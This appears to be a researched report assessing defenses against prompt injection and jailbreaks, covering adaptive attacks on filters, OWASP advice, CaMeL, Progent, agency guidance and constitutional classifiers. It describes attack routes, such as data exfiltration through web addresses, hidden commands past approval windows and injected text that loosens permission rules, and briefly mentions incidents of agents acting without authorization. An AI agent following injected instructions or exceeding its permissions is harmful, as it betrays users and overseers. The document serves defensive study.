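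Static tests had not revealed this. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, an agent does simulated office tasks while reading text that contains fixed attacks. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's inventors had reported 2 percent on the same benchmark. The results for the two prompt-based defenses are most relevant to OWASP's advice about structured prompts. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with a prompting defense and those that worked without one.

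These attackers had unusual advantages. They had a lot of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, they could see how confident it was that each attempt was malicious. A criminal emailing a stranger's assistant can't see that score and usually can't see the assistant's reply. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also used different benchmarks for different defenses, so their figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

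But the attackers did not depend entirely on these advantages. The attack on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time without using any knowledge of how the defense worked. Human participants, who had only limited feedback, produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. That was the combined result of 500 people competing for a prize, who are harder to stop than one casual attacker, but a popular assistant will attract more than 500 attackers.

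Some of this evidence could have informed the cheat sheet earlier. *Adaptive attacks* (Zhan and colleagues, March 2025) bypassed all eight of the prompt injection defenses it tested, with success rates above 50 percent, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

### How long each defense lasts

Later evaluations mostly agree, though their numbers vary widely with the strength of the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defenses for a small model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the static attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the adaptive attacks 41.8 percent. The gap was smaller on another model, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against some defenses that had done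 best in static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long defenses lasted. The researchers put three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them by sending messages as a hostile user would. The attacking model sent ten messages per round, learned from the replies and continued for up to 500 rounds. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

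After 25 rounds (250 messages), all five defenses that relied on a model's judgment had leaked something. The attacker had not fully broken any of them, but the worst leak scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. In longer runs, the attacker broke all five. The input filter, which combined a phrase search with a second model acting as a detector, failed in round 39. Security rules in the prompt failed in round 49, and labels marking the user's text as data failed in round 84. Telling the model which instructions had priority lasted until round 247, and putting the security rules at both the start and end of the prompt lasted until round 277. These figures appear to come from one long run per defense, so the exact order may be partly luck.

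In each of these longer runs, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly obtained most or all of the secrets. A developer who stopped testing after 250 messages would have seen only partial leaks and could not have known whether the breakthrough was 140 messages away or 2,500.

One defense, ordinary code that blocked any reply containing part of the system's instructions, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This supports output checking, one of OWASP's primary defenses, but in a narrower form than OWASP's sample, which looks for general patterns rather than the particular secrets the developer wants to protect.

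The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring checked for much the same thing. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret exactly, the assistant's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. If the model had given away a secret in altered form, both would have missed it. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems, and they recommend the company in the paper. Their simplest advice is that developers should keep secrets out of prompts where they can. That advice doesn't depend on the test results, since a model can't reveal a secret it was never given.

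Some researchers now attack their own defenses. *MINE* (November 2026) describes a method that removes suspicious passages from a document before the model answers questions about it. The researchers designed an attack that assumes knowledge of the method and all its settings, and it succeeded 4.76 percent of the time on one set of documents and 23.20 percent on another. This is better evidence than a static test. But it rests on one attack by the people who invented the defense, and Carlini and Wagner needed a second adaptive attack to beat the best of the image detectors they tested.

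### Benchmarks that everyone passes

Fixed benchmarks have become much less useful for judging models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed attacks in the early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks found by people are now becoming less effective too. Participants in a public competition run by the company Gray Swan found ways past the leading models of the time. But when Google DeepMind replayed attacks from the competition on recent models, the attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against Gemini and some versions of Claude.

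That is progress, since an attacker who copies an old attack will now usually fail against these models. However, replaying attacks that people devised for other models is a static test, even if those people adapted their attacks as they went.

The benchmarks also leave out many kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues sorted attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the injected text, whether it comes from a trusted source, and whether it takes effect immediately or waits for some condition. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of this range. Together, the benchmarks had no examples of 13 percent of the possible pairs of characteristics. When the researchers modified 40 AgentDojo cases to cover more kinds of attack, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

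Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a harder test with 100 scenarios. In each, an agent was doing one job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tried to make it use an unrelated tool, such as one for recording health data. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had a combined limit of 320 attempts per scenario. The researchers turned off the defenses that normally surround Gemini, so they were testing only the models' own resistance.

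| Model under attack | Attacks that succeeded within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Models differ enough that the company building the email assistant might gain more by switching from one of the weaker models to Gemini 4 Argon than by adding any filter in this section. But a third of the attacks eventually worked, so the developers still couldn't treat the model's training as a primary defense.

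These figures also depend on the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for 150 attempts. Its resistance fell to 87 percent only when another copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the testers used an outdated attacking model. Guidance that cites a model's resistance should name the attacking model and the date.

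Unusually, the attackers' goals in this test were mostly harmless. A model might log someone's blood pressure on request but refuse to forward an invoice to a stranger, so real attacks could be harder to carry out than these figures suggest. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognizes danger. They also note that an attacker may be able to combine several innocent-looking steps into a harmful result.

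They ran a smaller comparison with Gemini's surrounding defenses switched on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios and the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. A weaker version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and a publicly available attack tool succeeded in 2. The surrounding defenses may account for part of that low rate, but the attackers, goals and budgets all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the defenses contributed.

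### The second, tenth and hundredth try

Attackers succeeded far more often with repeated attempts on a prompt injection benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025. According to Anthropic, they succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one try, 33.6 percent with 10 and 63.0 percent with 100.

If every try had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ would give the following results.

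| Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

At 100 tries, the measured rate is much lower than the formula predicts, probably because some test cases are far harder than others. Suppose each try has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in half the cases and no chance in the other half. The first try then succeeds 5 percent of the time on average. After 100 tries, nearly all the easier cases have had at least one success, so the success rate levels off at about 50 percent, while the formula predicts more than 99 percent.

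But an attacker who learns from each failure can push the success rate above the formula's prediction. In the tests on Gemini 4 Argon, 13 percent of attacks succeeded within 150 attempts, which implies a chance of about 0.09 percent per attempt. From this, the formula predicts 26 percent after 320 attempts, but the measured rate was 34 percent. With only 100 scenarios, this difference could be chance, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the formula predicts the measured 90 percent almost exactly. The formula is therefore a rough guide at best, and a developer who needs to know the success rate after 100 attempts has to test 100 attempts.

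Rate limits offer only partial protection. The OWASP AI Exchange gives an example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions, which would take about a week at one per minute. At that rate, the 320 attempts in the Gemini tests would take five hours and twenty minutes. An attacker may also be able to practice on their own account with the same assistant and send the victim only an attack that works.

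Attackers can also spread their attempts across many users, which a limit on attempts per user would not stop. If the 4.7 percent rate held for a real assistant, someone who sent one message to each of 1,000 users would succeed about 47 times.

### Different advice from the same organization

A separate OWASP project publishes another document on the subject, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The latest edition came out in August and had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, by OWASP's count (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is first on the list, as it was in both earlier editions.

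Its advice differs from the cheat sheet's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get the model to follow their instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. The cheat sheet lists this approach under additional defenses. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that he now considers prompt injection unavoidable, though people once thought developers could largely avoid it with enough care, as they can with database injection.

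A developer who finds OWASP's Top 10 will start with permissions, while one who finds its cheat sheet may start with a list of forbidden phrases. Starting with permissions is the right order, because filters and prompt wording have fared poorly against adaptive attacks. The cheat sheet includes a warning that would justify this order, but OWASP has not reorganized the page around it.

The evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. For this edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records of AI incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Incidents made up a quarter of the weight in its ranking, and a vote by practitioners made up the rest. If OWASP had used incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

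OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If that is true, it is a point in favor of today's filters. But the count would also be low if few criminals had tried prompt injection yet, or if victims didn't notice that a hidden instruction had caused the damage. Google had the same difficulty with its XSS filter, which could have been stopping attacks without leaving any evidence. Telling these explanations apart would require companies to publish how many attacks their filters catch and how many they later discover the filters missed.

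### What filters are still good for

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a "useful–but limited–component" of a defense, since they are fairly easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Many real attackers are unsophisticated. If 1,000 people paste a well-known attack into an email and a filter stops 900 of them, the company has far fewer incidents, even though the filter doesn't stop a person who keeps rewriting the message.

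Some evidence also suggests that weak defenses are stronger together. Deep and colleagues combined all their defenses except the output filter and sent 5,000 attacks. Only 23 leaked anything, and none of those leaked secrets, although each of these defenses had failed badly by itself within 3,000 attacks. But this test used one attacking model against one target, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes combining detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to fool all of them at once. That is sensible, but MELON, which compares two runs, also works differently from an ordinary detector, and attacks usually beat it even without using knowledge of how it worked.

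Practitioners have to weigh a filter's benefit against its false positives. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90 percent of injections but also flags 1 percent of ordinary mail. For every injection it catches, it will flag more than 100 harmless emails, so deleting flagged mail would be a bad idea. The assistant could instead wait for the user to look at a flagged email before acting on it, so that a false positive would annoy the user but do little harm.

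This evidence supports listing input filters, prompt wording and trained resistance as extra layers against prompt injection, but not as primary defenses. An exact check for known secrets deserves a stronger recommendation, but only for preventing leaks of those secrets in their original form. A cheat sheet could include this advice on filters: "Filter incoming text to reduce casual attacks. Expect a persistent attacker to get through. Do not give the assistant any permission that would be unacceptable if the filter failed."

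## Limiting what an agent can do

A hidden instruction in an email does no harm until the assistant acts on it, and the assistant can act only by calling a tool. A developer can put ordinary code between the model and its tools to control which calls go through. In the invoice attack, the code could block the assistant from sending a file to an address the user has never written to, even if the attacker had completely fooled the model.

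This approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. That assumption is still realistic, since Kurakin and colleagues got past even the most resistant model in their November 2026 tests. The principle behind the approach dates from the 1970s, but the systems that apply it automatically to AI agents are much newer, and researchers have only begun to attack them seriously.

### A checkpoint outside the model

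In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks attempts to use a resource against a policy. It must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles that included least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the new agent defenses back to these ideas.

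Least privilege can protect the email assistant before any check runs. If users only want summaries, the developer can leave out the tool for sending mail, so no injected text can make the assistant send any. If users also want replies, allowing the assistant to reply only to people who have written to the user would not help much, because the attacker is one of those people. Letting it write drafts for the user to send would be safer.

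Tools can also do more than their names indicate. A tool that loads web pages can send data out, even though it looks read-only. An attacker may get the assistant to put private data in a web address on the attacker's server, and requesting that address sends the data there. A developer therefore has to consider what each tool makes possible, alone and combined with the others.

### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

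Language models have no equivalent of the parameterized queries that stopped SQL injection, an attack on databases. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far.

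In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it for interview. Training the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, or marking the CV as data, can make the attack less likely to work. But these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have, so he thinks there may never be a complete fix.

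He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix. He would rather they treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that others can trick into using its permissions for them. He argues that developers should limit the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and should consider not using one if they can't accept the remaining risk. He also fears that history will repeat itself. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

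Narisetty and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison. A change of structure solved SQL injection, rather than better detection of malicious queries, and developers can build some structure around a model even if they can't build it into the model itself. The two views are compatible because code can reliably control which tools an assistant calls but can't determine whether what the assistant reads is true.

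### How CaMeL sends one document

CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known attempt to build that structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which uses two models with ordinary code between them. Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Email the budget to the address in my note about Friday's meeting."

First, a planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the note. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

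```
note    = find_note("Friday's meeting")
address = extract("email address", note)
budget  = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

CaMeL then runs the program. When it fetches the note, it labels the contents with their source and with who may read them. A second, quarantined model, which can read the note but has no tools, extracts the address. The address keeps the note's label. Before sending the email, CaMeL checks the address, the file and their labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient already has permission to read the budget.

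Suppose an attacker has added a line to the note telling the assistant to forward every invoice to an outside address. The planning model never receives that line, so it can't add a step for invoices. The quarantined model receives it and may try to follow it, but can't send anything.

The attacker can instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address in place of the correct one. The program would then send the budget to the attacker while following the plan exactly. Only the policy check can prevent this. A policy that accepts any address in the user's notes lets the attack succeed, while one that rejects every address from a note stops the user from completing the task. The policy could also require the user's approval, but the user might approve the wrong address without looking closely. CaMeL therefore gives strong protection against unplanned actions, but protecting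 the details of a planned action depends on rules that somebody has to write for each application.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, while an undefended agent solved 84 percent. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a company that pays by the token could expect its bill to nearly triple.

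The CaMeL paper itself also demonstrates two ways private information could leak indirectly, one of which involves an attacker deliberately causing an error. CaMeL also does not try to prevent attacks that affect only text. If a poisoned document leads the assistant to write a misleading summary, no tool call looks wrong, and the user may still act on the summary.

### How Progent changes permissions during a task

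Developers who want CaMeL have to rebuild their agent around it. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) can be easier to adopt because it fits between an existing agent and its tools. Its rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, such as the recipient of a message, and it blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice has listed in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first, the rules only allow the agent to search for that email. Alice's list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules to allow messages only to that name. But one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the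 whole inbox to an outside address, which would require permission to send email.

Progent uses ordinary code to compare each proposed set of rules with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow, a change from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A change to the rules needs approval if it would allow anything the old rules blocked. Only 6 percent of changes needed approval in the researchers' tests, so a person could plausibly review all of those.

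The legitimate request for more permissions and the malicious one both arrived in an email. If Progent refuses all such requests, the agent can't finish Alice's list, but if it grants them all, the attacker may get permission to send mail.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for new permissions to simulate a careless user. Progent's guarantee about expanding permissions gives no protection when every expansion is approved, so the 1.0 percent reflects how well GPT-4o's rules blocked a fixed set of attacks. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success fell to zero. On a second benchmark, ASB, automatically written rules reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, and rules written by hand reduced it to zero.

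Hand-written rules have problems too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's output could cause the update step to loosen the rules by accident.

### Attacks aimed at the new systems

The headline figures for both systems come from static tests, as the early figures for filters did. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack on its one obvious weak point, the model that writes the rules. They injected text that presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorized, hoping the model would add a rule allowing it.

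Attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent, while with it ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and adaptive ones 2.6 percent. One of the three simulated applications had no successful attacks even without a defense, and excluding it raises these averages to about 39, 6 and 4 percent. The adaptive attack may have succeeded less often because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. The researchers call the result "one small-scale data point", and they used only one kind of attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

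In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under ordinary attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the agent got less done. But successful attacks fell by 84 percent while completed tasks fell by 40 percent, so Progent was blocking attacks selectively. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which bases its security products on this kind of defense, although they are open about the limits of their evidence.

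*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses more broadly, covering ten defenses and five models. The attacker didn't know which defense an agent was using and could observe only how often an attack succeeded. In each of six rounds per target, a language model reviewed earlier attempts and wrote a better one. The first number in the table is the percentage of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and the second is the percentage of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

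| Model running the agent | No defense | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 / 52.4 | 63.2 / 7.7 | 26.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 / 8.7 | 73.7 / 1.5 | 52.6 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 / 34.7 | 57.9 / 3.6 | 28.1 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 / 16.5 | 78.9 / 4.6 | 38.6 / 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 / 1.8 | 63.2 / 0.5 | 40.4 / 0.5 |

Both systems held up much better than the filter PIGuard, which stopped every static attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 percent of the adaptive ones. CaMeL was the more secure of the two, but it reduced task completion far more than its inventors' figures of 77 and 84 percent would suggest. The inventors had used a different model, OpenAI's o3, and Ma and colleagues left out one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found in their own tests that the reduction tends to shrink as models become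 more capable. That can't be assumed, though, because the DeepSeek model was the best at these tasks without a defense but completed fewer than half as many with CaMeL.

On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, two models completed 46.7 and 36.7 percent of the tasks without a defense, but only 6.7 and 1.7 percent with Progent. When attacks were present, the agents using Progent did what the attacker wanted slightly more often than what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs detailed policies for each application. The AgentDyn paper did test it, and reported that no attacks succeeded but that the agent completed no tasks. A defense's attack success rate is therefore of little use without the share of tasks completed.

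One of the successful attacks on PIGuard shows a problem that no permission system can fully solve. A user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker had altered the bill to include a small fee and a new account number, without adding any sentence that read like an instruction. Because the user had asked for a payment, a rule that allowed payments would not have stopped the attack. A rule that rejected any account number found in a file would also have blocked genuine bills. The bank would need independent information, such as a list of companies the customer has paid before.

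Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, which blocks sensitive actions when a detail such as the recipient comes from an untrusted source. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini with ROPE completed 43.3 percent of the tasks, close to the undefended figure, and only 2.9 percent of attacks succeeded. This result is far better than Progent's. But several of the same researchers invented ROPE, so independent researchers should repeat the test.

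These attacks are still modest. When Ma and colleagues prepared their attacks on Progent, they had a cheaper model write its rules than in the final test, so an attacker who practiced on the real configuration could do better. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses with much stronger attacks, but they did not test any system of this kind.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

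The first two agents correctly treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker, so the attack worked even though every agent had followed its rules.

Their solution sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and never with the new design. The security gap was small on that benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could target it, as the researchers did. Developers who connect several agents should not assume that the combination is as secure as its parts.

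### What national agencies recommended in 2026

Government guidance in 2026 mostly recommended the principle of least privilege. In May, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They call strict adherence to least privilege critical and tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

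The agencies' main example is a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies also warn about systems that check a permission at startup and keep relying on that result, which violates Anderson's requirement to check every access.

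That same month, the NCSC advised giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest possible time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It said that an organization unable to understand, monitor or contain what an agent does is not ready to deploy it. After several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorized, the NCSC published further advice in August on human oversight and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the August advice is interim and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Ristic's advice to use RC4 included no such notice that it was temporary.

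Australia's agency also advises organizations that use agents for cyber defense to increase the agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

The restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks will be the hardest part to follow. An ordinary inbox contains contracts, medical appointments and password resets, so a company that followed the restriction strictly could not use an email assistant. Many companies will use one anyway, and the advice on permissions will be more useful to them than the restriction.

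In his post, David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He mentions CaMeL only as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. He also passes on a simple rule from a discussion involving Simon Willison that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading mail from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools. Developers can apply the rule without waiting for CaMeL to improve.

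### Asking a person first

The joint guidance also calls for human approval of actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, according to TechInformed. Its examples include resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. It recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for language models also recommends approval for high-risk actions, along with least privilege.

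Many products already require users to approve an agent's actions. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) reviewed seven widely used AI programming tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* Cursor requires approval before it runs a command, but the researchers warn that users get tired of clicking and may approve a long list of changes at once, including a malicious one. Attackers can also hide part of a command where the approval window cuts it off. In one attack, approving a configuration once let an attacker keep running commands afterward. The researchers did not measure how often users approve actions they shouldn't, so we don't know how much protection approval requests give.

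People stop reading approval requests because almost all of them are harmless. If an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious, the user will see a malicious one about every 25 days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Approval probably works best when it is rare and specific. "Send budget.pdf to an address you have never used?" gives the user something to check, unlike "Allow the assistant to use email?" Ordinary code should decide when to ask, based on the action, because an attacker may be able to convince a model that no approval is necessary.

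Guidance should therefore recommend approval prompts as an extra safeguard for a few serious actions. Most people click through these prompts, so adding one gives a developer little reason to grant the assistant a permission they would otherwise withhold.

### Recommending the principle before the products

OWASP's cheat sheet on prompt injection could move least privilege to the top of its primary defenses today. The evidence for doing so doesn't depend on how models respond to any set of attacks. An assistant that can't send mail won't send an invoice to an attacker, whatever words the attacker chooses. Developers can still overlook what a tool can do or add permissions without removing old ones, but they can find those mistakes by reviewing the agent's list of tools and permissions. The recommendation should also specify what it covers, since limiting an agent's actions doesn't stop it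 from writing a misleading summary.

Progent and CaMeL differ in how ready they are to be recommended. Unlike most filters, both did well against the adaptive attacks researchers have tried, but those attacks were fairly weak. Both systems can also stop an agent from doing much of its work. Shi and colleagues installed Progent in real agent software, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and attack success stayed around 1 percent. This shows that developers can add Progent to existing products, but the tasks and attacks came from a benchmark, so the result does not show how well it works in deployment.

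The IETF's Experimental label would suit both systems for now. A cheat sheet could describe them as promising, list their drawbacks, and suggest trying them on agents with a small set of predictable tasks, whose rules developers can write and check by hand. Before calling either system a primary defense, the cheat sheet's writers should ask for results from ordinary use and for an independent attack by people who know exactly how the system works and have as much time and computing power as Nasr and colleagues had. A company that already runs such a system could publish how many legitimate actions it blocks and how often users approve a request they should have refused.

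## Jailbreak classifiers and rules that ask for the state of the art

Restricting an agent's tools does not help when a jailbreak gets the model to give a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Anthropic's main defense against such jailbreaks is a set of separate models, called constitutional classifiers, that screen what users ask and what the model replies. Anthropic described them in a paper in January 2025 and was using them in a product by May. Regulators have mostly avoided naming techniques like this one. They tend to ask for "state of the art" safeguards and leave others to work out what that means.

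### Training a classifier from written rules

The constitution is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a constitution for chemical weapons that allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks content about purifying restricted chemicals.

A model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests writes questions and answers for every category on the list. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add attacks generated by another model. They also add ordinary harmless questions, then train language models as classifiers to tell harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples. The researchers found it essential to list what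 is allowed, because otherwise the classifiers block too much.

One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

where *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens so far and *y* = 1 means that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the answer stops there. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also cuts off more legitimate answers.

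### Two systems behind the 2025 results

The researchers wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An attack that works only occasionally is therefore much less useful to such a person.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described how the system worked, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model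 would give.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in a product. The researchers then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

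These results come from two different versions. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the version with few refusals had faced only attacks prepared in advance. Some of those attacks were designed to get past classifiers, and 5,681 used techniques left out of the training data, so this was better than most static tests. The low refusal rate also depended on the narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

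The success rate without classifiers depends heavily on which attacks are counted. It was 86 percent in the automated test, where the researchers had removed prompts that failed against an unrestricted model, but only 14 percent on a sample of the human participants' attempts. The researchers think participants had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unrestricted model often gave nothing harmful. Anyone who writes in a cheat sheet that these classifiers "block 95 percent of jailbreaks" would need to specify which jailbreaks they mean.

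One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the error.

### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to jailbreak it into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

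Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Some of the conditions favored the attackers. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have fixed a weakness or investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers. But real attackers have longer than a week, and they don't have to report what they find.

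The challenge was an adaptive test by outsiders, and within two weeks of the paper's announcement it produced a less favorable result than the earlier tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that result, which also supported the company's advice to use the classifiers together with other defenses.

### Cheaper classifiers and fewer refusals

Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic started a new bounty program for that system the same month, so it was still paying people to attack the classifiers after deploying them. It also asked for reports of relevant jailbreaks found on public forums.

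*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers, which read each answer in the context of its question. The older classifiers judged questions and answers separately, and could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together.

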